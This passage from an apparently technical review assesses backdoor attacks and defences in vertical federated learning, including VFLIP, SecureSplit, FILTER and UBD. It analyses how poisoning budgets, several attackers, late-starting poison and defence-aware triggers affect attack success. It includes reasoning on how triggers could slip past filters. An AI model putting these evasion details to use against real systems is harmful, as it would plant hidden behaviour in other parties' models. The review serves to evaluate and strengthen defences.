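Every defence depends on some assumption about the attacker. For example, VFLIP's vote works only if most participants are honest, and SecureSplit's filter works only if most training examples are clean. Several groups have tested what happens when such an assumption is false, though mostly with attacks they designed themselves.

### Several attackers at once

VFLIP can handle at most three attackers whose triggers fit together, because it needs five votes to flag one of eight embeddings. Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP at this limit, with attackers who knew all the labels and shared a target class. Without a defence, these attackers succeeded more than 98% of the time.

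The table shows the attack success rate (%) under VFLIP, averaged over VILLAIN and the fixed-mark BadVFL. The first column of results is for a single attacker who knew the labels, among four participants. The last column is the success rate expected with three attackers if the model ignored the triggers and spread its ordinary errors evenly over the wrong classes.

| Dataset | One attacker of four | Three attackers of eight | Expected from errors |
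|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| CINIC-10 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Imagenette | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| NUS-WIDE | 9.4 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Bank marketing | 11.0 | 17.4 | 9.4 |

The extra attackers made almost no difference on CINIC-10 and Imagenette. On NUS-WIDE and the bank data, the rate was about twice what errors alone would explain, so some triggers probably got past the defence.

Dou and colleagues tested five attacks on CIFAR-10 using the same arrangement. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 87 to 99% of the time. SecureSplit reduced the success rate to 4 to 7% for four of the attacks and to 14% for the fifth, which was designed to get past SecureSplit. In the same test, the attacks succeeded 21 to 39% of the time against VFLIP, several times the rate that Cho and colleagues measured.

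Extra attackers are less of a threat to SecureSplit because it relies on a majority of clean examples rather than a majority of honest participants. If three attackers poison the same 1% of examples, 99% of the combined embeddings are still clean. The poisoned ones may even be easier to find, because when three attackers each move their part of a joined vector by 4 units, the whole vector moves by √(3 × 4²), or about 7 units.

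Zhao and colleagues found that defences gave much less protection in BVBench. In their tests on NUS-WIDE without a defence, two attackers with the same target strengthened each other, while two with different targets interfered with each other. With defences added, attackers who shared a target still succeeded about as often. When the targets differed, a defence could block one attacker and help the other.

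Suppose a customer's honest data favour "will default" by 2 points. The insurer's trigger adds 5 points to "will repay", and another attacker's trigger adds 5 points to "will default". The triggers cancel out, and the model correctly predicts default. If a defence removes only the second trigger, "will repay" wins by 3 points and the insurer's attack succeeds. An average over attackers can hide this effect. If one attacker's success rate falls from 60% to 10% and the other's rises from 60% to 90%, the average still falls from 60% to 50%.

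Zhao and colleagues give VFLIP as their example of a defence that helps one attacker, but its result may have a simpler explanation. Its averages in BVBench suggest that its models put nearly every example in the same class. If so, one attacker would look completely successful and the other completely blocked.

Neither FILTER's designers nor UBD's tested several attackers.

### More poison

Cho and colleagues raised the poisoning budget from 10% to 90% on all five datasets, and VFLIP's protection stayed stable. Training with noisy gradients limited the VILLAIN attack at small budgets, but its success rose significantly as the budget grew.

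This stability is a little surprising, because poisoned training examples with high anomaly scores raise VFLIP's threshold. But the budgets are presumably shares of the target class, so with ten equal classes, even a 90% budget would poison only 9% of a participant's embeddings. A very large budget may also distort the threshold less than a medium one. Once most of the target class carries the trigger, the autoencoder should learn to associate the trigger with that class, so the poisoned examples get low scores and the few clean ones look unusual. The trigger would still look unusual beside embeddings of other classes, where the attacker needs it to work.

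Dou and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.5% to 10% of all training embeddings on CIFAR-10. With SecureSplit, every attack's success rate stayed below 10%. With pruning as the defence, attack success exceeded 95% at a poison rate of 3%.

An attack that can poison only the target class can reach at most 10% of CIFAR-10's training examples, which is all 5,000 images of that class. The other 90% are still clean, so the test did not challenge SecureSplit's main assumption, that most examples are clean. Dou and colleagues' other three datasets also have ten classes. A loan dataset could challenge the assumption, because if 80% of past borrowers repaid, an attacker whose target class is "will repay" could in principle poison more than half of all examples. Dou and colleagues argue that such an attacker would be easy to detect, but SecureSplit would not detect the attack, because its median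 would then describe the poisoned examples.

FILTER has a similar limit because its last stage shuffles the labels of only the 10% of each batch that look most suspicious. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a batch may contain more poison than the filter selects. They used a poison rate of 3% in every experiment, including those on two datasets with only two classes.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested their UBD defence on CINIC-10 at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It remained effective, but its results against VILLAIN varied more at 1%. When few samples in a class are poisoned, k-means is more likely to split the class along some natural difference, which gives a poor estimate of the trigger.

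These three rates may miss the range where UBD is weakest, when most but not all of the target class is poisoned. If the rates are shares of the whole training set, they correspond to 10%, 50% and 100% of the target class. At 100%, both clusters carry the trigger, so it doesn't matter which one UBD picks.

### Poison that starts late or stops early

FILTER does nothing until epoch 85 of 100, so an attacker could wait until after that to start. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues tested an attacker who starts at epoch 90, when FILTER's new top model is already training on about 62% of each batch. They also tested one who stops at epoch 97, just before FILTER begins to unlearn the trigger. Both attacks succeeded less often than with the usual timing, and accuracy did not fall much.

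The late attack may have failed partly because it had only about ten epochs to work. Its success rate without a defence would show how much FILTER contributed to the failure.

An attacker who stops before unlearning starts avoids the unlearning step, since there are no triggered examples left to relabel. But this attacker did much worse than the 55% success rate VILLAIN reached when Hu and colleagues removed that step in another experiment. This is probably because the early stopper's last epochs were clean, and a network can lose a backdoor that nobody reinforces.

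SecureSplit filters every round, so attackers can't exploit a late start. When Dou and colleagues started the attacks at round 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 of 120, the attack success rate stayed between 2 and 9%.

### Attackers who know the defence

Cho and colleagues tested an attacker who, in the last epoch, also places the trigger on some examples of other classes to try to corrupt the training data of VFLIP's autoencoder.

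As the attacker did this more often, its success against VFLIP rose slightly, but its success without any defence fell significantly. The examples that mislead the autoencoder also train the top model not to associate the trigger with the target class.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker loses more than it gains by also putting its trigger on images outside the target class. Suppose it has put the trigger on 2,500 aeroplanes, half of the target class, and then adds it to 5% of the 45,000 other images, or 2,250. Only 53% of the triggered images are now aeroplanes, so the trigger is a much weaker sign of the target class. Yet 95% of the attacker's embeddings in every other class are still clean, so the autoencoder will still expect clean ones there.

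In the SecureSplit tests, the informed attacker uses the filter's median and radius to find the largest trigger that the filter accepts. Dou and colleagues measured success rates of 5 to 8% on their four datasets when one of four participants was an attacker, compared with 78 to 94% without a defence. With three attackers among eight participants, the success rate was 14%, the highest for any attack in that test.

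These results seem inconsistent, because if the filter accepts every triggered embedding, the server trains on the same poisoned data as it would without a filter, and the attack should work equally well. The undefended attack probably used a larger trigger, because it didn't have to pass a filter. If so, the success rate was low because the triggers small enough to pass were too weak to work. To confirm this, Dou and colleagues would need to report how large the accepted triggers were and how well the same triggers work without the filter.

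Neither test is very demanding. In each, the attacker takes an existing attack and changes one quantity, either how often it uses the trigger on other classes or how large the trigger is, rather than designing a new trigger around the defence. The people who built the defence also chose the attack, and they have little reason to look for one that defeats it. The SecureSplit attacker can see the median and radius of everyone's combined embeddings, which a real participant could not, but it can use that knowledge only to adjust one quantity.

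The other evidence is weaker still. Hu and colleagues changed only the timing of the attack on FILTER, and Chen, Xiang and colleagues used existing attacks against UBD. BVBench runs attacks mostly with their original settings and doesn't adapt them to each defence. The strongest evidence would come from a test in which an independent group designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence, but that test is missing.

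### Must an effective trigger look abnormal?

If every effective trigger looked abnormal, an informed attacker would have to choose between an attack that works and one that goes undetected. Results for the size score of Zhao and colleagues seem to support this. The score's area under the ROC curve (1.0 is perfect separation, 0.5 is guessing) was close to 1.0 for effective attacks but only 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time.

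If the scores of clean and triggered embeddings are normally distributed with the same spread, a server that accepts a 1% false positive rate would catch about 83% of triggers when the area under the ROC curve is 0.99, but only about 4% when it is 0.65.

But the least successful attacks mostly had no effect. In BVBench's main results, which cover nine attacks on six datasets, ten of the 54 success rates were below 20%. None of the ten was more than six percentage points above the rate for a model unaffected by the trigger, and several were below it. The finding therefore mainly contrasts working attacks with failed ones, and is little evidence of whether a working attack could be made less conspicuous.

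According to Zhao and colleagues, only two of these nine attacks, BackSplitVFL and VILLAIN, limit how unusual their embeddings can be, and neither limit is tight. They leave open whether future attacks could combine high success with normal-looking embeddings.

Two attacks suggest that these defences can fail. HASSLE, by He and Chang, succeeded over 99% of the time on Imagenette with embeddings that were closer to the average than honest ones. *Is the Trigger Essential?* reports a backdoor that needs no trigger. When embedding norms were limited, it succeeded 0.08% of the time on MNIST but 63% of the time on CINIC-10.

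The link between attack success and abnormal embedding length therefore holds for the attacks in BVBench, but not necessarily for others. An attacker can succeed with embeddings of normal length if the top model gives them enough weight.

Disagreement between participants is harder for an attacker to avoid. If the other participants' embeddings indicate the true class, a successful attack has to make the model predict a different one. But honest participants also disagree, especially when they hold very different kinds of data, and the more often they do, the less a server can conclude from a disagreement.

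### Settings the server cannot check

A server also needs something to compare suspicious embeddings with. Zhao and colleagues argue that a defence should not rely on having clean reference embeddings or knowing the number of attackers. By that standard, they consider none of the four vertical learning defences they reviewed practical: VFLIP, VFLMonitor, UBD and the detector by Yuan and colleagues. Their review doesn't include SecureSplit or FILTER, which need no separate clean set but do need most of the training data to be clean.

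Chen, Xiang and colleagues argue that any server needs validation data anyway to measure its model's accuracy. But the embeddings for that data would still come from the suspected participants.

Clean examples let a server measure false alarms, but not missed triggers. Zhao and colleagues found that both depend strongly on VFLMonitor's k, the number of likely classes it compares for each participant. A server could choose k to keep false alarms acceptable, but it wouldn't know how many attacks that setting lets through. It also can't adjust k finely, because k has to be a whole number. Noise added to gradients is similarly hard to set, because gradients differ in size between datasets and the same noise may be too weak on one and harmful on another.

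FILTER's distance threshold τ determines which embeddings count as copies of each other. Hu and colleagues tested four values on CIFAR-10. The table shows attack success and the range of clean accuracy, in per cent.

| τ | VILLAIN | Mask | He | BadVFL | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 14.3 | 94.9 | 24.4 | 68–69 |
| 0.001 (default) | 10.5 | 17.4 | 0.2 | 23.3 | 69–71 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 0.2 | 24.4 | 66–70 |
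| 0.1 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 65–69 |

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the BadVFL attack did best at the largest value of τ, by more than the usual variation between experiments. This doesn't fit the trade-off they describe, in which a larger τ gives a stronger defence and lower accuracy. A server that raised τ to be safe could make itself more vulnerable to BadVFL, and it couldn't notice this without knowing the trigger.

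The right value of τ also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If a bottom model's embeddings were ten times as long, all distances would be ten times as large, and a threshold of 0.001 would be ten times as strict. The same value worked against the He attack on all five of FILTER's datasets, but it may not suit another network. A server could instead set τ as a fraction of the median distance between embeddings of the same class, which it can calculate without knowing anything about the attack.
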